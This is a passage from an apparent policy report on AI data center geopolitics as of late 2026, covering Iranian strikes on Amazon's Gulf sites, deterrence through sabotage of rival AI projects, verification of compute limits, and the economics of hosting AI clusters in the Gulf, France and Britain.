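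Two American policies have given allies reason to worry. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for chip exports worldwide. The government never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

Its replacement requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though it does not ban sales to allies. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet monthly reporting requirements, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Malaysian company may therefore have to wait for a licence while an American competitor in Malaysia does not. The exemption gives those countries a reason to accept American owners, which leaves them with less control over the sites they host.

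Trump's threat of 20 November went further, since it could affect any ally that wants an American company to build a data center there. He promised "a tremendous tax" on companies that build them abroad, but gave no details and said he had not yet told his own officials, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. Only Congress can impose taxes, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* points out, and Democrats will control both houses from January, so the tax looks unlikely. The administration could still use export licences to slow foreign projects.

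Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, responded that American companies have good reason to build abroad because keeping everything in one country makes them vulnerable. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, replied that Australia was becoming America's backup without having one of its own. He said Australia had "a lease" rather than sovereignty if one press conference in Washington could cast doubt on its AI projects.

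## Few visible sites are easier to attack and easier to inspect

A state that doesn't host or own a data center, or supply its chips, can still take it offline by attacking it, as Iran did to Amazon in March 2026. Large AI sites are easy targets because of their size, fixed location and need for constant power, which also make them easier for other governments to monitor.

### The strikes on Amazon

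The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

Two of the sites, both in the UAE, took direct hits, and a drone that struck nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes Amazon's notices, which list structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting.

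Amazon divides each cloud region into at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centers within 100 km of each other, so that the others can take over if one fails. Halverson's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure* reported that the UAE region lost two of its three zones and that the third struggled with the extra traffic. The strikes disrupted about 60 Amazon services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Banks and payment companies in the region had outages.

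A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere on Amazon's advice. Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

Amazon said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its services were designed to withstand, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Zones protect well against accidents, which seldom hit two places at once, but less well against an attacker who can hit several in the same war.

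Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility. They said they had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the US military, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*.

### Threats against Stargate UAE

In April the Guards released a video threatening to destroy Stargate UAE, a 1 GW AI site under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, if the United States carried out threatened attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure (The Next Web, *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). The site is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has already attacked.

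The threat was still current in late November. A ceasefire agreed in June had collapsed, the United States was blockading Iran, and American forces were still occasionally striking Iranian targets, according to International Business Times UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's security chief, said attacks on US-linked data centers in the region could start the century's worst economic crisis.

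Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf* reports that analysts CNN consulted expected a sustained campaign to seriously harm Gulf economies but not to collapse the American economy. They are probably right about the American economy, since most AI compute is in the United States. An individual developer that relied on a Gulf site would have more to lose.

### Why power and cooling are weak points

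An attacker can disable a data center without destroying its servers, because they need uninterrupted power, cooling and communications. Andreas Krieg, a security researcher at King's College London, makes this point in UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables*.

A 1 GW site has to remove about 1 GW of heat at all times. Much of the cooling equipment has to be outdoors, and substations usually are too. Backup generators help during an ordinary power cut, but not if the cooling equipment or the wiring inside the site has failed.

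Guards, fences and cameras keep out intruders but do little against an attack from the air, and the buildings are too large to hide, as WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out. AI sites are even more exposed than the cloud sites that Iran hit because they tend to be much larger.

### What a developer would lose

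Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the other numbers needed to resume training. With common settings, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send that to another site in about three hours. A developer that started sending a new copy every four hours would lose at most about seven hours of work. If it kept every copy at the damaged site, it could lose the whole run, as some Amazon customers permanently lost their data.

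Replacing the computing capacity is harder. Suppose a developer loses its main site halfway through a 100-day run and can free up half as much compute elsewhere. The remaining 50 days of work then take 100 days, so the model is at least 50 days late. If Anthropic had lost New Carlisle at the end of 2025, it would have kept about 60% of its compute, but customers and experiments were already using much of that, and it would have had to choose how much to divert to training.

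Rebuilding takes longer still. Colossus 2's compute equals about three and a half weeks of Nvidia's expected 2026 output, but a developer replacing it would have to queue behind other customers for chips and could wait more than two years for large transformers. Losing one site would therefore probably delay a leading developer by months without ending its programme. An attack on several sites at once would do more damage, because the developer might have nowhere to move the work.

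### Hardening, air defence and dispersal

The UAE is considering all three for its planned 5 GW AI campus, of which Stargate UAE is the first phase. The rest of the campus will probably become a network of sites across the country, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned. Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect cost or timing.

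| Measure | Added cost | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling | More construction and duplicate equipment | Cooling equipment still needs open air |
| Building underground or inside mountains | Excavation and more difficult cooling | Heat, size, and power lines at the surface |
| Interceptors and jamming | Equipment and crews for as long as the threat lasts | Some drones get through; no help against sabotage or hacking |
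| Dispersal | A separate grid connection, backup supply and cooling system at every site | More sites to defend; training may slow down |

Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. A defence that stopped 99% of them would still have let about 28 through. Air defence can greatly reduce the danger, but a site full of expensive, fragile equipment also needs protection against whatever gets past it.

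A gigawatt of AI capacity costs at least $50 billion, so the full campus would cost at least $250 billion. Most of the extra cost of dispersal comes from duplicating power and cooling equipment, while fibre between the sites would add very little to the total. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, also warns that splitting a cluster can reduce its training performance.

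A small country has less room to spread its sites out. The UAE campus is within 200 miles of Iran, and any parts moved to other emirates would still be within Iran's range. Amazon's separate zones did not save its Bahrain region. Backup sites on another continent would give much better protection, but the data and jobs would then leave the UAE.

### Threatening a rival's AI projects

Iran attacked data centers as part of a wider war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that major powers might attack them to stop the AI project itself. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The argument has four steps:

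1. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that overwhelm its rivals, perhaps including their nuclear forces.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use it peacefully, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They could disrupt the project, because it would depend on a few huge data centers, a fragile chip supply chain and companies with weak security.
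4. If the leading state expected this, it would hold back or negotiate.

The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would act before its rival succeeded. The state might start with cyberattacks and covert sabotage, turning to missile strikes only if those failed.

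The proposal is both a prediction and a recommendation. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, tests the prediction for a case in which the United States leads and China feels threatened. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war:

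0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

All three numbers are personal judgments. Delaney notes that the third affects the second, because China is less likely to act if it expects a strong American response.

**Warning signs.** The main trigger that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Delaney replies that companies automate research gradually, so there may be no clear moment to act. David Abecassis thinks the decisive stage could take only days or weeks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that most projections allow months or years and that vague threats can still deter. The United States, for example, has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response.

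The point about vague threats is reasonable, but it depends on each side being able to see roughly what the other is doing. A satellite can show that a data center is running, but not whether people or AI systems are directing the research inside.

A missile strike on American or Chinese soil could start a war between nuclear powers, and poor intelligence could lead to a strike on a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without their proposal, and that agreed steps of escalation would make it easier to manage. Their answer is only partial, because governments that prepare and publicly justify such attacks may also become more willing to carry them out.

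The Iranian strikes weaken the objection that attacks on civilian AI infrastructure are too far outside normal state behaviour. They are weak evidence for the rest of the theory, because Iran was already at war, hit sites in countries without nuclear weapons, and was not trying to stop a superintelligence project.

A determined state might try to protect its training by putting it underground or spreading it across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this would take time and money, which would slow the project, and that a rival would take the effort as a sign of hostile intent. Their point about delay and expense holds for now because the largest sites are so concentrated, but it will weaken if training across distant sites works at frontier scale.

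The UAE has good reason to protect its campus from Iranian drones, but the same concrete and interceptors would also protect a secret race for superintelligence. A rival could not easily tell which purpose they served. Supporters of MAIM would have to ask governments to leave valuable sites somewhat exposed, a hard request after March 2026.

### What inspectors could measure

Hendrycks and Khoja see threats as a way to get states to accept inspections. States could also agree to inspections without threatening each other. Large sites make inspection easier in either case, because outsiders can find them in satellite images and a few inspectors could cover much of the compute used for frontier training.

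| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Construction, cooling equipment and signs of operation | Small sites and the purpose of the work |
| Power readings | An upper limit on the amount of computing | Which model is running, and why |
| Network readings | Whether chips exchange data as ordinary training requires | Training methods that need little communication |
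| Site visits | The number and type of chips, and signs of tampering | Chips in other places |
| Chip records | How many chips each owner should have | Smuggled chips and unreported production |

Suppose a meter shows that a site ran at 100 MW of IT power for 100 days. At 40% utilisation and with 8-bit arithmetic, the site could complete about 3 × 10^26 operations with Horinger's mix of chips, or about 8.5 × 10^26 with Stargate Abilene's. Both totals are below 10^27, so the meter reading alone could rule out a run of that size. A more precise estimate requires knowing the chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a mixture of old and new chips makes some checks difficult.

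The pattern of power use may also help distinguish training from inference, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because much of its work is inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests limiting the speed of links between chips so that they can run models but not train them. Such a limit would block ordinary training, in which chips exchange large amounts of data, but it might still let a site generate millions of reinforcement learning attempts and send them to a training cluster elsewhere.

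The draft treaty would require continuous monitoring at declared clusters. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already combines visits to nuclear sites with round-the-clock surveillance. At AI clusters, inspectors could watch the entrances to make sure nobody secretly adds or removes chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this as highly feasible within two years and cites the START nuclear treaty as a precedent.

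Inspectors would not need to open every rack. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests checking random chips or racks for tampering with remote monitors. If Colossus 2 used only Nvidia's 72-chip racks, it would have about 8,000 of them. If someone had tampered with 1% of these, a random check of 300 would find at least one with a probability of about 95%:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

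Serial numbers and sales records could reveal chips that are missing from declared sites. Smuggling has already left large gaps in these records. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought enough chips into China by the end of 2025 to supply four simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^27 operations each. The records would also have to cover Huawei's production, which American export data cannot cover.

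### Pacing proposals and the US-China dialogue

These methods became more relevant in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants governments to be able to block risky training. Under his proposals, developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

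Power readings and site visits could help enforce a block on a large training run, because the run would occupy a large cluster for weeks. They would be much less useful for enforcing the waiting period. A company could use chips that also serve customers to run the new model for research, and the site's power use might look the same. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the companies addresses this better, since the evaluators could check who is using the model and for what.

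The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI directly. Axios reports that Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China called for keeping AI under human control.

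Verifying a shared limit on training would take far more than satellite images. But inspectors from the United States and China could learn about the chips and security in each other's clusters. Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up nuclear agreements during the Cold War, and the first agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. For AI, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes trial audits of data centers as a later step. The United States and China could more easily start with a list of declared sites above an agreed size, because each side could check much of it from space.

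### How far to disperse

Spreading compute out protects it from attack but makes a limit on training harder to verify. With Fairwater Atlanta's chips and 8-bit arithmetic, the run of 10^27 operations needs about 120 MW of IT power. A developer that split the run equally among 20 sites would need only 6 MW at each, and sites that small are hard to distinguish from ordinary data centers. Low-communication training could make such a split possible, but developers have tested it only on much smaller models. Training on thousands of consumer devices would be even harder to detect, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that this would undermine checks based on AI chips.

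Moderate dispersal would provide most of the protection of wide dispersal while complicating verification much less. If a developer replaced one 5 GW campus with five 1 GW campuses, far enough apart that one attack could not reach them all, losing one site would reduce its capacity by 20% instead of 100%. Each campus would still be too large to hide. Going from five sites to fifty would reduce the loss from one attack only from 20% to 2%, but inspectors would have ten times as many sites to visit.

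## The Gulf states as hosts

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are within range of Iranian missiles, but both are still building large AI sites, and American companies are still signing up to use them. The two countries offer electricity, government support and a great deal of money. So far they have little AI capacity running, and no Gulf site is known to train frontier models.

### Power, planning and money

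In the UAE, state-backed companies plan power plants, transmission lines and much of the demand together, so a favoured data center does not wait behind unrelated projects. Zanon thinks competitors will find this coordination harder to copy than the energy supply. The coordination helps explain why Carnegie's researchers estimated a time to power of only 22 months there before the war.

The United Arab Emirates already has gas plants and the Barakah nuclear plant. The renewable energy company Masdar and EWEC, which buys Abu Dhabi's electricity, are adding 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries at a cost of $6.1 billion. The project is designed to supply a steady 1 GW from 2027. EWEC and the utility Taqa are also building a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra specifically for data centers. It costs $980 million but will need fuel for decades.

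Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites a researcher who found that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States, although Zanon describes the UAE's power as cheap. Companies in the UAE also cannot buy electricity directly from a solar farm, which is a problem for those with clean energy targets.

Money may attract developers more than power does. The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion, and Epoch AI suggests that companies plan Gulf data centers partly to attract investment from these funds. Several deals fit that explanation. In November 2025 the Saudi company Humain signed a framework with xAI that covered 500 MW of power and $3 billion in equity, according to IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026). Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial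 intelligence* reports that the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

### The May 2025 agreements and the chip rules

President Trump visited both countries in May 2025. In Abu Dhabi, he and his hosts announced a 5 GW campus led by G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. G42 is building the first 1 GW, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States in return for advanced American chips.

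In Riyadh, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain with hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, starting with 18,000, for up to 500 MW of computing capacity. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which had launched that month, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

These announcements did not settle who could import the chips. For the UAE, a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 did. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out how it works:

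- UAE government agencies can receive advanced AI chips without a licence. State-owned companies do not share this exemption.
- Approved American companies and their subsidiaries can do the same. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. Anthropic is not among them.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same access until 6 April 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep it.
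- Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence.

The April deadline gives Washington considerable power over G42 just as Stargate UAE is due to expand. The rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, which still depends on separate American approvals.

The rule also provides for favourable review of licence applications involving MGX. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had used a digital currency issued by a Trump family business for a $2 billion investment, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. The Commerce Department justifies the rule by citing the UAE's export controls and its military partnership with the United States.

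### Announced, permitted, under construction and operating

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW campus | Humain: about 3 GW by 2030, more than 6 GW by 2034 |
| Permission to import chips | No licence needed for listed companies | American approval needed |
| Under construction | Stargate UAE, 1 GW | First 100 MW at Oxagon, among others |
| Operating | No confirmed capacity at Stargate UAE | 467 MW of data centers of all kinds in early 2026 |

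The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE should open in 2026. In October an executive at a state AI company said work had never stopped during the war, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the phase as almost finished. On 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described the opening as due that year, so the phase is best counted as nearly built. The other 4 GW of the campus is only planned, and officials are now redesigning it as a network of smaller sites.

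The Saudi figure of 467 MW comes from the communications ministry, via the Saudi Press Agency and then IT Business Net. The ministry reports growth from 68 MW in 2021 to 440 MW at the end of 2025. The 467 MW is spread across more than 60 facilities, an average of less than 8 MW each, so most of it must be ordinary data centers. The figures look more like installed capacity, although IT Business Net describes the 467 MW as power that the sites actually draw. If they are installed capacity, actual use would be lower.

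Humain's chief executive says the company will have 250 MW online by the end of 2026 and 1.7 GW in 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain’s next build goes to tender, Aramco fills the pipe order books* (2026). The second target is more than three times the capacity of every data center in the country in early 2026. The schedules of individual projects make it hard to believe:

- **Nvidia chips:** 14 MW should arrive in late 2026 and another 70 MW from mid-2027, subject to final agreements.
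- **Oxagon, on the Red Sea:** Humain and its partner DataVolt have begun the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW, MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports. The cloud company Nebius has a preliminary agreement to take up to half of this, starting in late 2027.
- **Al-Saad, in Riyadh:** Humain was seeking a builder in October for a 100 MW data center that would open in two halves, in October 2028 and January 2029. It has also chosen a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6 GW campus in the same district.

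Humain has other partnerships that could add capacity sooner. But it expects a 100 MW building to take until early 2029, so it is unlikely to add nearly 1.5 GW in one year.

### Training or inference?

The first phase of Stargate UAE, which should hold about 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, will be big enough to train a large model. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100e, like the Nvidia chips in the first batch at Colossus 2, the total is 250,000 H100e. At 40% utilisation and in 8-bit arithmetic, the cluster could finish a training run of 10^27 operations in about 58 days, but it would have only a sixth of the compute at Colossus 2.

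The owners mostly describe uses other than training. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to advanced models. Both uses are inference. Humain plans to sell much of its capacity to cloud customers and has set aside 50 MW for an unnamed American client's "advanced AI workloads", which could mean training or inference. Until a developer says otherwise, Gulf sites are best treated as future inference capacity that could also support some training.

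### What a 1 GW cluster would use

The yearly electricity use of a cluster with 1,000 MW of IT power follows from its PUE. IT Business Net gives 1.18 as typical for a modern site in the UAE:

1,000 MW × 1.18 × 8,760 hours ≈ 10.3 TWh

That is the use at full load. The table also shows the result if the chips average 60–80% of capacity, as at other large AI sites:

| IT power | Whole site | Yearly use at full load | At 60–80% | Share of UAE demand in 2025 (173 TWh) at 60–80% |
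|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 236 MW | 2.1 TWh | 1.2–1.7 TWh | 0.7–1% |
| 1,000 MW | 1,180 MW | 10.3 TWh | 6.2–8.3 TWh | 4–5% |
| 5,000 MW | 5,900 MW | 51.7 TWh | 31–41 TWh | 18–24% |

If the announced gigawatt already includes cooling, these figures are about 18% too high. All the data centers in the UAE used about 3 TWh in 2025, and Wood Mackenzie expected the total to be just over 6 TWh in 2030. Stargate UAE alone would use at least that much, so the forecast probably leaves out most of its demand.

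The summer peak is harder to meet than the yearly total, because the site's cooling needs the most power just as air conditioners strain the rest of the grid. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the 1 GW cluster would draw 1,200 to 1,400 MW. August nights are especially difficult because air conditioners keep running after solar panels stop generating.

The solar and battery project and the Al Dhafra gas plant could together supply 2 GW, day and night. That would cover Stargate UAE with 600 to 800 MW to spare, if other customers did not take the power first. The full campus would draw 6 to 7 GW at its peak and need at least another 4 GW of dependable supply. In the Carnegie model, the extra cooling needed in a hot climate lowers the value of a 100 MW site by only about $60 million, or 0.6%.

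Saudi Arabia has a larger grid, which was delivering electricity at an annual rate of about 321 TWh in early 2025. Humain's longer-term pipeline of 6.6 GW would use about 58 TWh a year at full capacity, or 18% of that. The more immediate limit is local delivery, because the substations for Humain's largest sites went to tender only in 2026.

### How the war changed the case

The war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which the UAE needs for construction materials, and made it harder to attract engineers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled what this might do to a 100 MW site in the UAE:

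| | No war | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | None | 6 months | 1 year |
| Extra construction cost, excluding computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance, as a yearly share of capital cost | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with an American site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the prolonged war, the UAE falls from first to sixth place among the ten countries, and even that scenario's insurance cost may be too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million per $100 million insured. At about $38 million per megawatt, a 100 MW site costs $3.8 billion. If the quoted price is for one year, full cover would cost $190 million a year, compared with $38 million in the prolonged-war scenario. Over twelve years, discounted at 6%, the difference is about $1.3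 billion, or 13% of a typical site's value. Prices that high would probably not last twelve years, and an owner might insure only part of the site, but insurance could cost more than the delay.

Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, also affected data centers elsewhere. In April, Epoch AI examined what would happen if the closure lasted many more months. The strait had carried about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by around 70%. American prices stayed stable because US export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers could not bid for more American gas.

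Epoch AI expected chip factories to keep running. TSMC spends less than 3% of its revenue on electricity and could outbid most other buyers for fuel and for helium, which chip makers also need. Higher power prices might lead companies to cancel some planned data centers in Europe and Asia, but probably not to close existing ones.

The greater danger was to Gulf sites and investment. Pipelines that avoid the strait were carrying just over 5 million barrels of oil a day, compared with the 20 million that used to pass through it. Epoch AI thought the lost income could reduce Gulf investment in AI, which it estimated at tens of billions of dollars a year. This would hurt developers that rely on outside investors more than it would hurt the hyperscalers, which pay for most construction from their own profits and borrowing.

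The crisis outlasted the two-week ceasefire of 8 April. The strait was still effectively closed on 23 April, according to Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026). A ceasefire agreed in June also collapsed. On 10 October Yemen's Houthi movement attacked Riyadh's airport, killing at least 13 people, and Saudi Arabia postponed its main investment conference until 2027.

The conflict has therefore lasted long enough to resemble Carnegie's prolonged war, but Stargate UAE's first phase does not seem to have been delayed by a year. Abu Dhabi has also continued to invest. MGX closed a fund of nearly $50 billion in the summer, although investors from around the world contributed. In early November, regional funds were reportedly discussing investing in a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

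Saudi finances are harder to interpret. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Humain wants to rely less on its shareholder and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion for a data center fund. The war may have made outside money necessary, but a company planning 6 GW would need it anyway.

### Should American developers rely on the Gulf?

Supporters point first to speed and money. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) argues that American opposition to data centers and delays in connecting them to the grid are pushing developers to look abroad. The UAE can offer them land, power and investment together. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues that the war has not changed the fundamentals of the Gulf's case, including its capital.

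The Gulf's small scale limits this argument. Epoch AI doubts that the region would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers, because its economies, workforces and grids are small. The UAE can reply that it is building new power plants for its planned five gigawatts of data centers, but so far this is convincing only for the first gigawatt.

Supporters also argue that if the United States refuses to sell chips to the Gulf, China will sell them instead. For now, Huawei could not replace Nvidia there. At the efficiency of its Horinger site, filling 1 GW would take about 476,000 H100e, more than half of Huawei's expected output for 2026, and filling 5 GW would take nearly three years of output at that rate. The argument will be stronger if Huawei can make many more chips.

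Critics worry that chips or models could reach China through the UAE because of G42's ties to China, which its government had to promise to cut. The Commerce Department answers that it keeps an export control officer in the country and still requires licences for companies it has not approved. Those measures can help track hardware but are less useful against model theft.

Surveillance is harder to address with export rules. The official who oversees the UAE's national security also controls the company building its main AI site, so customers have reason to ask who could see their data. In Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026), Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's head of cyber security, says data centers need protection as "sovereign assets", including from suppliers with remote access. Such protection addresses concerns about outside attackers but not about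 access by the government itself.

Some developers have accepted Gulf investment despite such concerns. Epoch AI quotes a leaked memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his decision to seek it although he was uneasy about enriching "dictators". Taking investment from the Gulf carries less risk than depending on a site there, because an investor without control cannot switch off a cluster.

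The war makes instability the most concrete objection to hosting clusters in the Gulf. G42 says it continually reviews the campus's security, and OpenAI reports good progress there. Developers can limit the danger by using the Gulf for inference, which is easier to move elsewhere than a large training run.

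## What allied democracies can offer as hosts

America's democratic allies can offer electricity, land and customers, but they have little AI capacity running. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that the major AI data centers publicly reported in Europe seemed to have less compute combined than Amazon's New Carlisle site. They knew of no major AI site operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. The Gulf states are investing in AI sites in Europe. Abu Dhabi's MGX part-owns France's largest AI project, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund is backing a data center at a British power station.

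Counts of ordinary data centers are a poor measure of AI compute. Euronews (2026) lists 529 in Germany and 523 in the United Kingdom, more than China's 449, yet China has far more AI compute than either. No ally is known to host an AI site as large as Malaysia's DayOne Nusajaya, which has about 584,000 H100 equivalents according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*.

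### Four hosts compared

| | France | United Kingdom | Nordic countries | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Nuclear; net exports of 89 TWh in 2024 | Peak demand of 45 GW in 2025; data centers have requested 73 GW | Hydropower and wind | Hydropower and gas |
| Time to power, June 2026 estimates | About 2–3 years | 34 months; 5 years or more for many grid connections | About 2–3 years in Finland; Norway has paused grid reservations | Probably 2–3 years |
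| Largest operating AI site | No confirmed figure | No confirmed figure | No confirmed figure; 0 MW at Narvik, Norway, in July 2026 | No confirmed figure |
| Largest site in progress | Fouju: 1.4 GW announced, first 96 MW due in early 2028 | Drax: first 100 MW announced for early 2028 | Narvik: 92 MW of IT power projected for the end of 2026 | No confirmed figure |
| Owner of that site | MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia | Brookfield and Qatar's fund are the investors | Nscale probably owns the chips | – |
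| Government policy | Prepared sites | AI Growth Zones; priority for "strategic" sites | Low power taxes and faster permits, with new limits in Norway | Provinces ration power |

### France

France generates more electricity than it uses, mostly thanks to its nuclear plants, and its net exports averaged about 10 GW in 2024. The government has also identified twelve data center sites with completed land permits, and four near power stations that can connect to the grid almost immediately.

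The largest project, Campus AI, belongs to MGX, Nvidia, the French AI developer Mistral and the French state investment bank Bpifrance. ChannelNews' *Campus AI double son objectif de capacité en France à 3 GW* reports that the partners plan 1.4 GW at Fouju, a village near Paris, and up to 3 GW across France. In June 2026 they chose a contractor for the Fouju substation. The first 96 MW should open in early 2028, about three years after the announcement.

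Fouju's price is realistic. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* puts it at €50 billion ($58 billion), or about $41 million per megawatt, which is close to the cost per megawatt of Fairwater Atlanta. MGX has announced €7.5 billion for the national expansion. At Fouju's price per megawatt, that would pay for only about 210 MW, including chips, so most of the additional 1.6 GW depends on money from other investors or customers.

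Mistral has helped turn the plan into construction contracts by agreeing to be the first customer. It could use up to 200 MW at Campus AI and wants 1 GW by 2030 (Alliancy, *Campus AI prépare jusqu’à 3 GW de capacité de calcul*). In March it also borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for its own data center (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). But French demand may not use all the capacity Mistral builds. Microsoft has agreed to use part of Mistral's European computing capacity in a deal worth billions of dollars (La Clé Publique, 2026, *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne*).

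Some of Fouju's 650 residents are worried about the project, and the regional environment authority called its scale "extraordinary", but so far this has not stopped it.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has plenty of customers and proposed data centers but too few grid connections. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) cites figures from Ofgem, the energy regulator, showing that the queue of large electricity users waiting for connections grew from 41 GW to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025. Data centers account for about 73 GW of that, in 315 projects, and just 40 of them account for 31 GW. Britain's existing data centers have about 2 GW.

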